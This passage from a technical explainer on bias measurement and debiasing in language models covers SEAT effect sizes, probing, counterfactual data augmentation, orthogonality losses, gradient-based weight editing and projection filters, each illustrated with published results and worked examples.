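Method 1 removes 90% of the association but leaves $d$ unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator shrink together. Method 2 removes half of the association, and $d$ goes up. The effect size measures how consistently the two sets differ rather than how much. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that the less the associations vary within each set, the closer $d$ gets to its maximum, which is 2 if the standard deviation divides by $n$.

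When each set contains only one word, there is no variation within the sets, so $d$ always takes its largest positive or negative value. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) compared "dog" with "cat" in static word vectors, using "womanly" and "manly" as the attributes. The associations differed by only 0.001, but $d$ was 2.0.

They also got a p-value of 0 for that pair, but this comes from how the permutation test counts splits. Two words allow only two splits, and the original formula counts only splits whose statistic is strictly greater than the real one's, so it counts none. May and colleagues also count ties, which would make the p-value 0.5. The four-word example has six splits, and only the real one reaches the observed statistic of 0.16, so $p = 1/6$. A large effect size can therefore occur with weak evidence, as Kurita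 and colleagues also point out.

A $d$ of 0 is ambiguous too. If the math words had associations of 0.10 and −0.10, and the arts words had the same two values, $d$ would be 0 even though every word was more associated with one gender than the other. If debiasing worked perfectly and every association became exactly 0, $d$ would be 0/0, which is undefined.

Psychologists conventionally call effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, but those labels don't suit this test well. In the experiment on names and careers that Caliskan and colleagues replicated with word vectors, the effect size was 0.72 for human subjects and 1.81 for the vectors. This doesn't mean the vectors are two and a half times as biased as people, because the human figure reflects variation between people and the vector figure reflects variation between words.

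Printing the numerator next to $d$ would expose a case like Method 1. It wouldn't make different models fully comparable, though. Schröder and colleagues show that the association can be rewritten as

$$s(w,A,B) = \cos(w,\ \hat a - \hat b)\,\lVert \hat a - \hat b\rVert$$

where $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the averages of the male and female vectors after scaling each vector to length one. The largest possible association is the distance between those averages, and this differs from model to model.

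### From words to sentences

BERT has no fixed vector for a word such as "algebra", so SEAT, May and colleagues' sentence version of the test, puts each word into several templates that add as little meaning as possible. "Adam" becomes "This is Adam.", "Adam is here." and "The person's name is Adam.", and "freedom" becomes "This is freedom." The encoder turns each sentence into one vector. For BERT, May and colleagues used the vector of the classification token. SEAT then applies the word test's formulas to the sentence vectors.

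The templates put each word into several sentences, so a first name, for example, yields about eight. The permutation test shuffles these sentences as though they were separate pieces of evidence. This is probably one reason May and colleagues found significant results more often with sentences than with single words, although the effect sizes tended to be smaller.

May and colleagues used SEAT to test BERT-large and six other encoders. For associations of male and female names with career and family words, BERT's effect size was 0.08, compared with 1.74 for a simple average of GloVe word vectors. For European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect sizes were 0.05 for BERT and 0.52 for GloVe. The researchers warned against concluding that BERT was nearly free of these biases, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

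Their results also gave them reason to doubt the test. Comparing math with arts is nearly the same as comparing science with arts, yet the p-values for BERT were 0.00001 and 0.14, respectively. They suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity might be a poor measure for sentence vectors. Later work partly supports both explanations.

### How the analyst's choices change the score

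The choice of words matters a great deal. May and colleagues wrote alternate versions of several tests that replace first names with general terms such as "woman" and "man", or the reverse. Meade and colleagues ran both versions on an unmodified BERT-base:

| Test | With first names | With general gender terms |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.931 | 0.090 |
| Math and arts | 0.937 | −0.124 |
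| Science and arts | 0.858 | 0.783 |

From the first two rows, a reader could conclude there is either a strong gender bias or almost none. The 0.931 is far from the 0.08 that May and colleagues reported for the same test on BERT-large. Papers often summarise the six results as the mean of their absolute values, here 0.620, which hides both the disagreement between them and the negative sign. Static vectors are just as sensitive. Ethayarajh and colleagues found "door" more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman".

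Delobelle and colleagues tested how the choice of template and vector affects bias scores. They drew 20 random subsets of ten professions and scored each subset with every template. If the templates are neutral, they should all rank the subsets similarly by bias. With the classification token's vector, the correlations between templates were weak and sometimes negative. Even "There is the ____" and "The ____ is there" had a slightly negative correlation. The results were more stable across templates with the inserted word's vector.

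A separate check of the templates compared the probabilities a model gives to gendered words in the blank. May and colleagues' templates differed little from one another on this measure (divergences of 0.05 to 0.22), whereas a sentence about an engineer differed by 1.49. So the templates are fairly neutral about gender. Since the same templates gave steadier results with word vectors, the classification token seems to be the larger problem. This fits Devlin and colleagues' warning against relying on that token's vector before fine-tuning.

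Researchers compute SEAT scores from several different vectors. *MABEL* (2022), which proposes a debiasing method, passes the classification token's vector through one more layer of BERT before computing the score. Delobelle and colleagues describe other variants that average the vectors of all the tokens, or take the target word's vector from the first four layers instead of the last. Any of these is defensible, but two SEAT scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of vector, so readers can't tell whether a paper's score is comparable to others unless it says which kind it used.

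Cosine similarity also causes problems in these models. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.82 between 2,000 random vectors from BERT, which means nearly all of them point in roughly the same direction. If all words shared this similarity equally, it would cancel out in the subtraction inside $s(w,A,B)$. But a few directions with very large variance dominate the cosine, and they may affect some word lists more than others.

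Ono and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the space so that every direction had equal variance. They then repeated ten word-level tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. For BERT, five of the ten results changed. All three race tests lost significance, and the effect size for science and arts rose from 0.48 to 1.15.

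After the correction, BERT's cosines matched human ratings of word similarity better (a correlation of 0.66, up from 0.56) but matched ratings of sentence similarity worse (0.58, down from 0.63). There is a good case for correcting word-level tests, but it is unclear whether to correct SEAT, which compares sentences.

### Probes: training a classifier to find gender

To probe a model, a researcher freezes its weights, collects its vectors for texts with a known gender label, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vectors. The simplest score is accuracy on texts held out from training. If half the labels are female, guessing gives 50%, and accuracy well above that means the vectors contain information about gender.

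Accuracy can mislead, partly because a probe may memorise its training examples. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, therefore used a measure called compression, which Voita and Titov had proposed in 2020. It treats the probe as a way of encoding the labels in as few bits as possible. The probe trains on a small part of the data, predicts the labels of further examples, then trains on a larger part, and so on. A correct label to which it gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a coin toss costs 1 bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. For $n$ labels with two possible values,

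$$\text{compression} = \frac{n}{\text{total bits used}}$$

A value of 1 means the probe does no better than a coin toss. The value is high when the probe predicts well after seeing only a few examples, so it measures both whether the representations contain the information and how easily the probe can extract it.

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies and then probed the classification token for the person's gender. For some versions, they altered the training data by repeating examples (oversampling) or dropping them (subsampling) to balance the number of women and men in each occupation, or by deleting names and gendered words (scrubbing). They also ran CEAT, a version of the word association test that combines effect sizes from many natural sentences.

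| RoBERTa model | Compression of gender | CEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 5.61 | 0.12 |
| Pretrained only | 10.12 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned, original data | 4.12 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned, oversampled | 8.52 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned, subsampled | 3.57 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned, scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.23 |

The four fine-tuned models did not differ significantly on the association test, but the oversampled model and the scrubbed one differed fivefold on the probe.

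The top row shows that a probe can extract gender from a network with random weights, which has learned no stereotypes. Gender was even easier to extract from this network than from the ordinary fine-tuned model. This is probably because biographies are full of names and pronouns, and even random weights preserve traces of the input words. A high probe score therefore needs a baseline like this one before anyone attributes it to what a model has learned.

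The score also depends on which label the probe predicts. In a second experiment, Orgad and colleagues masked the pronouns and trained a probe to predict each profession's stereotypical gender from the vector of the profession word. They tested it on professions it had not seen. Compression for the pretrained model was 0.96, slightly worse than random guessing. This probe comes closer to measuring stereotypes, whereas the one on biographies mostly measures whether the vectors encode that a text is about a woman.

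### Why SEAT and a probe can disagree

A model can have a SEAT score near zero even when a probe can easily predict gender from its representations. The simplest reason is that the score and the probe may be based on different words. A probe trained on sentences containing "he" or "she" can succeed because the vectors differ between the two pronouns, even if math and arts words do not differ in how close they are to either pronoun.

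The association test and a probe can also disagree about the same words. Schröder and colleagues' formula shows that the test uses only one direction in the space, the line from the average female vector to the average male one, while a probe can combine all 768 dimensions of BERT-base. In the invented example below, the female-to-male line runs along the first coordinate, and each occupation's vector has length one.

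| Occupation | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Plumber | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Nurse | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Secretary | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The average association is zero both for engineers and plumbers and for nurses and secretaries, so $d$ is 0. But a probe that uses the second coordinate separates the male-dominated occupations from the female-dominated ones without error. A debiasing method that deleted the first coordinate would not remove that information.

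Whether gender information should be removed depends on the claim. To show that a model contains no trace of gender, a researcher needs a probe to fail to recover it from the model's representations, and a SEAT score near zero is not enough. If the claim is only that math words are no more male than arts words, the probe doesn't need to fail, and the researcher might not want it to, because a model that can't tell "he" from "she" will struggle to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

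## How do methods that retrain or edit the model work?

Some debiasing methods change a model's weights, while others only filter its output. Methods that change the weights differ in where they target bias: in the word counts of the training text, in the geometry of the representations, in the predictions, or in particular weights. The choice of target also makes some bias scores easier to improve than others.

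### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is based on the idea that bias comes from uneven counts in the training text. It swaps gendered words in that text, so that "he is an engineer" becomes "she is an engineer", and trains the model on the result.

One-sided augmentation trains on the swapped sentences alone, while two-sided augmentation keeps the originals as well. The difference matters a lot, as an invented corpus of 100 sentences about engineers shows:

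| Training text | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" | Share of "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| One-sided | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Two-sided | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A model that has learned the original ratio and then trains on the one-sided text moves from 80% towards 20%. It passes 50% on the way, so the outcome depends on when training stops. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem. Training public models further on one-sided text moved their bias measures more than training on two-sided text did, but it sometimes reversed the original link between gender and profession.

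One version of two-sided augmentation pretrained BERT-large from scratch for a million steps, which took 36 hours on a large array of Google's TPU chips. Few research groups can afford that. Meade and colleagues instead started from the public BERT, which had already trained for a million steps on unbalanced text, and trained it for 2,000 more steps on two-sided text from Wikipedia. Both procedures are called CDA, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same result.

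### What goes wrong with the swaps

The swap needs a list of word pairs. Meade and colleagues used 57 pairs for gender, such as "actor" and "actress". Their list pairs "her" with both "him" and "his", because "her" can be an object or a possessive. "The nurse handed her her coat" should become "The nurse handed him his coat", but a program that looks up each word separately will write either "him him coat" or "his his coat". Software that labels each word's grammatical role can fix this case, but it doesn't help with "lady", which the list pairs with both "gentleman" and "lord".

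Dictionary-based word swapping also makes errors when words have several meanings. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, used a popular dictionary to swap gendered words in online biographies, and it changed a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" to "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The dictionary also lacked "herself", so one output said that a man named Anthony took up programming "after teaching herself some Python".

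Names are harder to swap because they carry gender but are too numerous for a short list. Swapping only the pronoun in "Laura discovered her passion" gives "Laura discovered his passion", which trains the model on a mismatched name and pronoun. Tokpo and Calders describe three earlier remedies. Lu and colleagues left out sentences with proper nouns, which wastes data and leaves the names' associations intact. Zhao and colleagues replaced names with placeholders, although real text is full of names. Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2019) used US Social Security records to pair male and female first names of similar frequency, so that Laura could become Anthony. They also swapped about half of the texts in place, rather than adding a swapped copy of every text, to keep the word statistics closer to those of natural text.

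Tokpo and Calders trained a text generator to swap words, using examples that had been swapped with a dictionary and then repaired by other language models. They measured fluency by perplexity under a small GPT-2 model, where lower is better. On biographies, the generator scored 59.7 and Hall Maudslay's dictionary 59.8, so the repairs made almost no difference. The generator did better on online comments, scoring 92.8 against the dictionary's 109.5.

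In languages with grammatical gender, a swap has to change several words. French "un chanteur heureux" (a happy singer) becomes "une chanteuse heureuse". Zmigrod and colleagues (2019) handled this by analysing each sentence's grammar and changing every word that has to agree.

Race and religion involve more than two groups. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out that random replacement can then merge groups. "The priest visited the mosque" involves two religions, but replacing each word independently might give "The rabbi visited the synagogue", which involves only one. Their algorithm prevents this by assigning each group in a sentence its own replacement group. With Christian, Muslim and Jewish terms, this sentence has six possible assignments, including the original, and the algorithm samples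 two. The algorithm doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous words. Meade and colleagues' word list for race includes "black", "white" and "asian", so a literal swap would also change the "black" in "black car".

### Does CDA reach beyond its word list?

Webster and colleagues noticed that CDA helped most on tests built from the same gendered words as the swap list. For DisCo, one of their measures, a model fills in sentences such as "Maria studied ____ at college", and the score is the number of answers that occur significantly more often with one gender. For BERT-large, CDA cut this number from 1.0 to 0.1 per template when the sentences used terms on the list, such as "the poetess". With first names, which were not on the list, it fell only from 3.4 to 3.1.

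They then ran CDA on names beginning with A to M and tested the model on names beginning with N to Z as well. They replaced each name with another of the same gender, the opposite gender, or a randomly chosen gender.

| DisCo score for | Before | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered terms | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

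Webster and colleagues took the last column as a sign that CDA weakens a general concept of gender and not just individual words' links to gender. But in the same-gender column, replacing Maria with Laura, which does nothing to balance women and men, lowered the score for names A–M as much as replacing Maria with a man's name did. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the extra training or the greater variety of names. The changes for names N–Z are also small, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary across runs.

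CDA is most directly suited to improving scores on tests that compare listed words around an occupation, such as Kurita and colleagues' templates or the "he" and "she" ratios of Hossain and colleagues. It is less effective against indirect associations, because it doesn't change a text that mentions netball and nursing but contains no listed word.

### Rewriting the swapped sentences

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) point to another weakness of CDA. Swapped sentences don't resemble the text the model first learned from, so training on them can damage its general language ability. The paper's method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words as usual and then has a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rephrase each sentence with more context.

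Parihar and colleagues then filtered the rewritten sentences, because a small model may not learn well from a large model's prose. For each sentence, they sampled several rephrasings and grouped those that imply one another. They then computed the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different meanings. They dropped the 30% of sentences with the highest entropy and fine-tuned the target model on the rest.

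| BERT | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modeling score | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| Plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain CDA is in language modeling, where it lost about one point and plain CDA lost more than 11. However, in Meade and colleagues' tests, plain CDA also lowered BERT's score by only about one point, from 84.17 to 83.08. Parihar and colleagues trained on news commentary, and their scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes through the data, so the large loss may be due more to that training schedule than to swapping words. The rewriting may also introduce stereotypes, because the large language model has them too and the entropy filter removes ambiguous sentences rather than those with stereotyped context.

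### Raised dropout

Dropout randomly sets a share of a network's values to zero at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally use it to stop a model from memorising its training data, and turn it off when the model is in use. BERT's default dropout rate is 10% for both the attention weights and the hidden activations, which are the values that pass between layers.

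Webster and colleagues raised these settings to 15% and 20% and trained the public BERT-large for another 100,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text, without swapping any words. They hypothesize that attention reinforces associations between the words in a sentence, and that interrupting it more often weakens the gendered ones. This method needs no word list, so it could in principle work for stereotypes that nobody has thought to list.

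Nothing in the procedure singles out stereotypes. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) notes that the model may also fail to learn desirable associations. Webster and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. One of their tests measures how closely a model's choice of whom "she" refers to follows the share of women in each profession. The correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10, but accuracy at working out what words refer to also fell, from 0.93 to 0.88.

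ALBERT is a useful check on the hypothesis because its public version has no dropout. Adding 5% dropout lowered the same correlation from 0.50 to 0.21, but the DisCo score for names rose from 3.1 to 3.9. If dropout simply weakened gendered associations in the model, both should have fallen. Webster and colleagues also picked the dropout settings that gave the lowest bias measures, and compared the result with the public model rather than one given the same extra training at normal dropout. The attention explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't isolate it. Dropout doesn't target particular words, so no bias test gives it a built-in advantage.

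### Training representations to be orthogonal

A more direct approach is to define a measure of bias and train the model to reduce it. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) treat bias as a property of the model's representations, so the vector for "nurse" should share nothing with the vectors for gendered words.

They first collect sentences that contain a single attribute word, such as "she", or a single target word, such as "nurse". For each attribute word $a$ and layer $i$, they average the word's vectors over all its sentences to get $v_i(a)$. The loss then multiplies this average with the vector $E_i(t,x)$ of each target word $t$ in each of its sentences $x$:

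$$L_i = \sum_{t}\ \sum_{x \in \Omega(t)}\ \sum_{a} \big(v_i(a)^\top E_i(t,x)\big)^2$$

$\Omega(t)$ is the set of sentences that contain $t$. The product inside the brackets is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, so training pushes the vector for "nurse" towards a right angle with the vectors for "she", "he" and every other attribute word.

A model could reach zero by making its vectors useless. A second term therefore penalises any movement away from the original model's vectors, for every word $w$ in the sentences $\mathcal{A}$ that contain attribute words:

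$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{A}}\ \sum_{w \in x}\ \sum_{i} \big\lVert E_i(w,x) - E_i^{\text{original}}(w,x)\big\rVert^2$$

The full loss is $0.2\,L_i + 0.8\,L_{\text{reg}}$. Kaneko and Bollegala tried several versions, and the best overall applied the loss to the target word's vector in all layers.

This method should improve SEAT scores, because a word at right angles to every male and every female vector has zero similarity to both groups. But the loss also penalizes similarity that is equal for both groups, which SEAT does not count as bias. If "nurse" has a dot product of 0.5 with both "he" and "she", SEAT measures no bias, while the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Some of that similarity is legitimate, since all three words refer to people. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for static vectors kept the shared part and removed only the direction that separates male words from female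 ones.

Kaneko and Bollegala also included an unusually good control, in which they trained BERT with the same loss but drew the target and attribute words at random from the combined list.

| BERT-base | Names with career or family (SEAT-6) | Math or arts (SEAT-7) | Science or arts (SEAT-8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Orthogonality loss | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
| Same loss, random words | 1.16 | −0.08 | −0.29 |

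The intended words did better only on the test of names with career and family words, whose development data Kaneko and Bollegala had used to tune the method. On the other two tests, random words gave scores as close to zero or closer. Another test, of inference, gives a classifier pairs of sentences that differ in an occupation and a gendered word. It records how much probability the classifier gives to the correct answer, "neutral". The average rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with the intended words and to 85.8% with random ones, so here too, much of the improvement (roughly two thirds) didn't depend on which words the loss targeted. For RoBERTa, random words did much worse than the intended ones on all three SEAT tests, which counts in the method's favor.

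RoBERTa also shows that the preserving term doesn't always preserve what the model learned. Its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 93.8% to 78.1% after debiasing, although BERT's barely changed. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that RoBERTa and ALBERT are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lose what they learned in pretraining.

### Matching predictions across groups

Other methods define bias as a difference in the model's predictions. If two prompts differ only in using "man" or "woman", the model should predict the same words for the blank. Auto-Debias (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) is an early example. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes it as a method that first builds prompts on which the model's predictions for the two groups differ strongly, then fine-tunes the model to shrink the distance between those predictions.

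Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, present HEIMAT, which tries to do without fixed word lists. It works in four steps:

1. A chatbot, DeepSeek, fills in six templates to make prompts about everyday situations, such as a person who often appears in a hospital.
2. The model under treatment predicts the words that describe who the person is, which reveals the groups it associates with the situation.
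3. Further prompts make the model list related words, so that "woman" might lead to "man" and "girl". Substituting these words gives a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.
4. Fine-tuning reduces the differences between the model's predictions across each set.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Liu's JSS score also uses. For $n$ prompts with predicted distributions $p_1$ to $p_n$, the loss averages the distributions and then measures how far each one lies from that average:

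$$L_{\text{JSD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}\Big(p_i\ \Big\Vert\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\Big)$$

An invented example with three occupations shows how it behaves, using base-2 logarithms:

| Prompt | Nurse | Doctor | Teacher | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: "woman" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.151 |
| Before: "man" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| After: "woman" | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.009 |
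| After: "man" | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | |

The gap between the prompts shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10, a quarter of its original size, but the divergence shrinks to about a seventeenth. The loss is then almost zero while a clear difference remains, so the training signal is weak. A stereotype score would not reflect the improvement because it ignores the size of a preference.

The divergence is also zero whenever the predictions for every group agree, even if they are nonsense. Kaneko and Bollegala's loss includes a term to limit this kind of damage, but the HEIMAT loss consists of the divergence alone. BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks still hardly changed, from 79.24 before debiasing to 79.09 after, though each model had further training on those tasks before the test.

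CrowS-Pairs with its original formula comes closest to what these methods train, because both compare predictions for the same words when the group mentioned changes. HEIMAT's gender score on that dataset fell from 58.01 to 50.00. Lan and colleagues debiased only for gender and race, but other scores also changed unexpectedly: religion fell from about 71 to 44, sexual orientation fell from about 68 to 45, and age rose from 55 to 63. They suggest that different biases are connected inside the model. Another possibility is that the fine-tuning disturbed the model's predictions in general, and the shifts past 50 in untargeted categories look more like that.

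Lan and colleagues acknowledge a deeper objection, that some differences between groups are real. For example, Christians are more likely than others to be in churches, and a loss that forces equal predictions penalizes this difference just as it would a stereotype.

### Changing only a few parameters

Full fine-tuning updates all of BERT-base's 110 million weights. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested whether CDA works when the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small addition. They compared three kinds:

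- An adapter is a small network inserted into each layer. It compresses each 768-number vector to 16 numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original vector. Across 12 layers this takes 304,320 parameters, less than 0.3% of the model.
- Prefix tuning adds 16 trainable vectors to the keys and values, the two sets of vectors that the attention mechanism in each layer works with. This takes 294,912 parameters.
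- Prompt tuning puts 16 trainable vectors in front of the input and changes nothing else, which takes only 12,288.

The data and the objective are those of ordinary CDA, so the assumption about the source of bias is the same. The added assumption is that a small correction is enough to undo it. For gender, with means and standard deviations over five seeds, the results for BERT were:

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Pseudo-perplexity |
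|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.25 | 60.28 | 5.17 |
| Full fine-tuning | 56.11 ± 2.15 | 56.43 ± 0.72 | 5.52 |
| Adapter | 51.68 ± 0.52 | 56.04 ± 0.43 | 4.93 |
| Prefix tuning | 53.59 ± 0.19 | 57.82 ± 0.46 | 4.43 |
| Prompt tuning | 57.56 ± 1.41 | 58.07 ± 0.60 | 4.64 |

The adapter did about four points better than full fine-tuning on CrowS-Pairs and varied much less between seeds. On StereoSet, the two scores were too close to tell apart. Prompt tuning did not improve the CrowS-Pairs score, so the size and placement of the addition matter. All three additions worked less well for race and religion.

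The small additions also made the model better at predicting language than the original, as measured by pseudo-perplexity, while full fine-tuning made it worse. Part of that improvement is probably because the training and test data both came from Wikipedia.

Xie and Lukasiewicz chose their training settings by how well the model predicted balanced text rather than by its scores on bias tests. Webster and colleagues and Kaneko and Bollegala both tuned on bias measures, so their improvements on those measures are less convincing. Xie and Lukasiewicz's training also needs only a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and a developer can store the small addition separately from the model.

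### Editing weights with gradients

Every method so far relies on training to find which weights to change. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) try to learn this directly. They start with the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and rate at which the prediction error would change if that weight increased. They collect gradients as data, rather than using them to update the weights as ordinary training does.

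Take the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ____ could". The factual gradient $\nabla_+$ comes from treating "she" as the correct answer, and the counterfactual gradient $\nabla_-$ from treating "he" as correct. In an invented model with three weights, they might be

$$\nabla_+ = (-0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.1), \qquad \nabla_- = (0.4,\ 0.3,\ -0.1)$$

and their difference is $(-0.8,\ 0,\ 0.2)$. The second weight matters equally for both answers, perhaps because it helps the model recognise that a pronoun belongs there, so it drops out. What remains concerns the choice between "she" and "he".

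Drechsel and Herbold then train a small network to predict this difference from the factual gradient. All the information has to pass through a single neuron, whose value $h$ lies between −1 and 1:

$$h = \tanh(W_e^\top \nabla_+ + b_e), \qquad \text{dec}(h) = h\,W_d + b_d \approx \nabla_+ - \nabla_-$$

$W_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ each have one entry for every weight of the language model, so the network has about three times as many parameters as the model it is used to study. Because it has only one neuron, the network has to learn a single scale that explains most of the differences. Sentences about women and men land near opposite ends of this scale, and sentences with other words masked mostly land near zero, although the network never trained on those. For BERT-base, the correlation between $h$ and gender on unseen sentences was 0.96, or 0.71 with the neutral words included.

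The last step changes the language model's weights $W$ directly:

$$W' = W + \alpha \cdot \text{dec}(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and the chosen $h$ sets its direction. If female sentences correspond to $h = 1$ and male ones to $h = -1$, adding $W_d$ makes "he" more likely and "she" less likely everywhere. Setting $h = 0$ adds only $b_d$, which makes the correct pronoun less likely for both genders, so the pronoun depends less on the name. Drechsel and Herbold combine 15 values of $h$ with 16 values of $\alpha$ to make 240 edited models, then look for one with less bias whose language modeling stays close to the original.

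They leave out the layer that predicts words, so the edit must change the layers that applications keep. This is an advantage over methods that train the whole model, which could make some of the improvement in a layer that developers discard.

GRADIEND's main weakness is its training data, because the gender sentences contain no clues to gender other than names. Knowing that Alice is probably "she" is not a stereotype, so the method relies on the assumption that the weights linking names to pronouns also link nurses to women. If they do, the edit weakens both links and makes the model somewhat worse at matching names to pronouns; otherwise, it mostly affects names. GRADIEND should do best on tests that compare "he" with "she" in a blank, since its gradients come from that choice. An older method, PCGU, uses sentences more directly related to stereotypes. Gandhi and colleagues explain that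 it compares the gradients for "his" and "her" in sentences such as one about a surgeon's patient, then fine-tunes only the weights where the two differ most.

### Robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this lets common kinds of text dominate, so that further training can amplify bias concerning groups that are rare in the data. Their method, RobustDebias, uses distributionally robust optimisation, which in its basic form minimises the error of the worst-off group $g$ instead:

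$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $P_g$ is the set of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the prediction error. Suppose 90% of the sentences concern gender, with an error of 2.0, and 10% concern religion, with an error of 3.0. One update would lower the gender error to 1.8, and another would lower the religion error to 2.5. The average error would be 1.92 after the gender update and 2.05 after the religion update, so ordinary training favors the gender update. Robust optimization favors the religion update because it lowers the worst error from 3.0 to 2.5.

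RobustDebias sorts sentences into six hidden groups according to their representations, instead of using fixed groups. It does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The autoencoder's training gives more weight to sentences about rarer types of bias. The language model then trains on the sentences it predicts worst within each group. This method doesn't need lists of gendered or religious words, but it does need every sentence to be labeled with the type of bias it concerns.

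Gandhi and colleagues trained BERT to predict masked words in HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences about demographic groups. With sentences about gender, race and religion, the StereoSet stereotype score was 59.15 after ordinary training and 52.25 after RobustDebias. When they added larger numbers of sentences about body type, age and ability, the scores were 63.93 and 56.46. A version with hidden groups but no weighting scored 53.32 with the first set of sentences and 57.44 with the larger set, so the weighting lowered the scores by only about one point. Each figure comes from a single run.

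It isn't obvious why this should reduce stereotypes. In the basic setup, the groups are types of bias, such as gender and religion, rather than social groups, such as women and men or Christians and Muslims. A model could predict sentences about gender and sentences about religion equally well and still put "she" next to "nurse" every time. Unlike the orthogonality loss or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the objective doesn't compare social groups with each other. It most directly targets equal prediction accuracy across topics, which StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT don't measure.

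## How do methods that filter representations or outputs work?

A filter edits the representations or word probabilities a model produces, without changing the model's weights. A developer can add it to a trained model and remove it later.

### Subtracting a gender direction

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection method from words to sentences. Their method, SentenceDebias, has four steps:

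1. List attribute words in matched sets, such as "man" and "woman" or "church", "mosque" and "synagogue".
2. Find real sentences that contain these words, and swap the words to make matching sentences. The sources include Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and dialogue from the television series *Friends*.
3. Turn all the sentences into vectors, and use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which matching sentences differ most.
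4. Remove those directions from the vector of every new sentence.

If $v_1$ to $v_k$ are the directions, each of length one, the filtered version of a sentence vector $h$ is

$$\hat{h} = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_j)\,v_j$$

Suppose the sentence vector is (3, 4) and the only bias direction is (1, 0). Their dot product is 3, so the filter subtracts 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4).

In Bolukbasi and colleagues' version of the third step, the analysis first subtracts the midpoint of each pair, so that only the difference between "he" and "she" remains. Liang and colleagues' printed formula instead subtracts the average of all male sentences from each male sentence, and likewise for female ones. Taken literally, this would remove the average gender difference before the analysis could find it, so the formula probably contains a notation error.

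The paper's SEAT effect sizes for BERT-base are:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family, first names | 0.477 | −0.096 |
| Career and family, gender terms | 0.108 | −0.437 |
| Math and arts, gender terms | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Math and arts, first names | 0.254 | 0.194 |
| Science and arts, gender terms | 0.399 | −0.075 |
| Science and arts, first names | 0.636 | 0.540 |
| Mean of absolute values | 0.354 | 0.256 |

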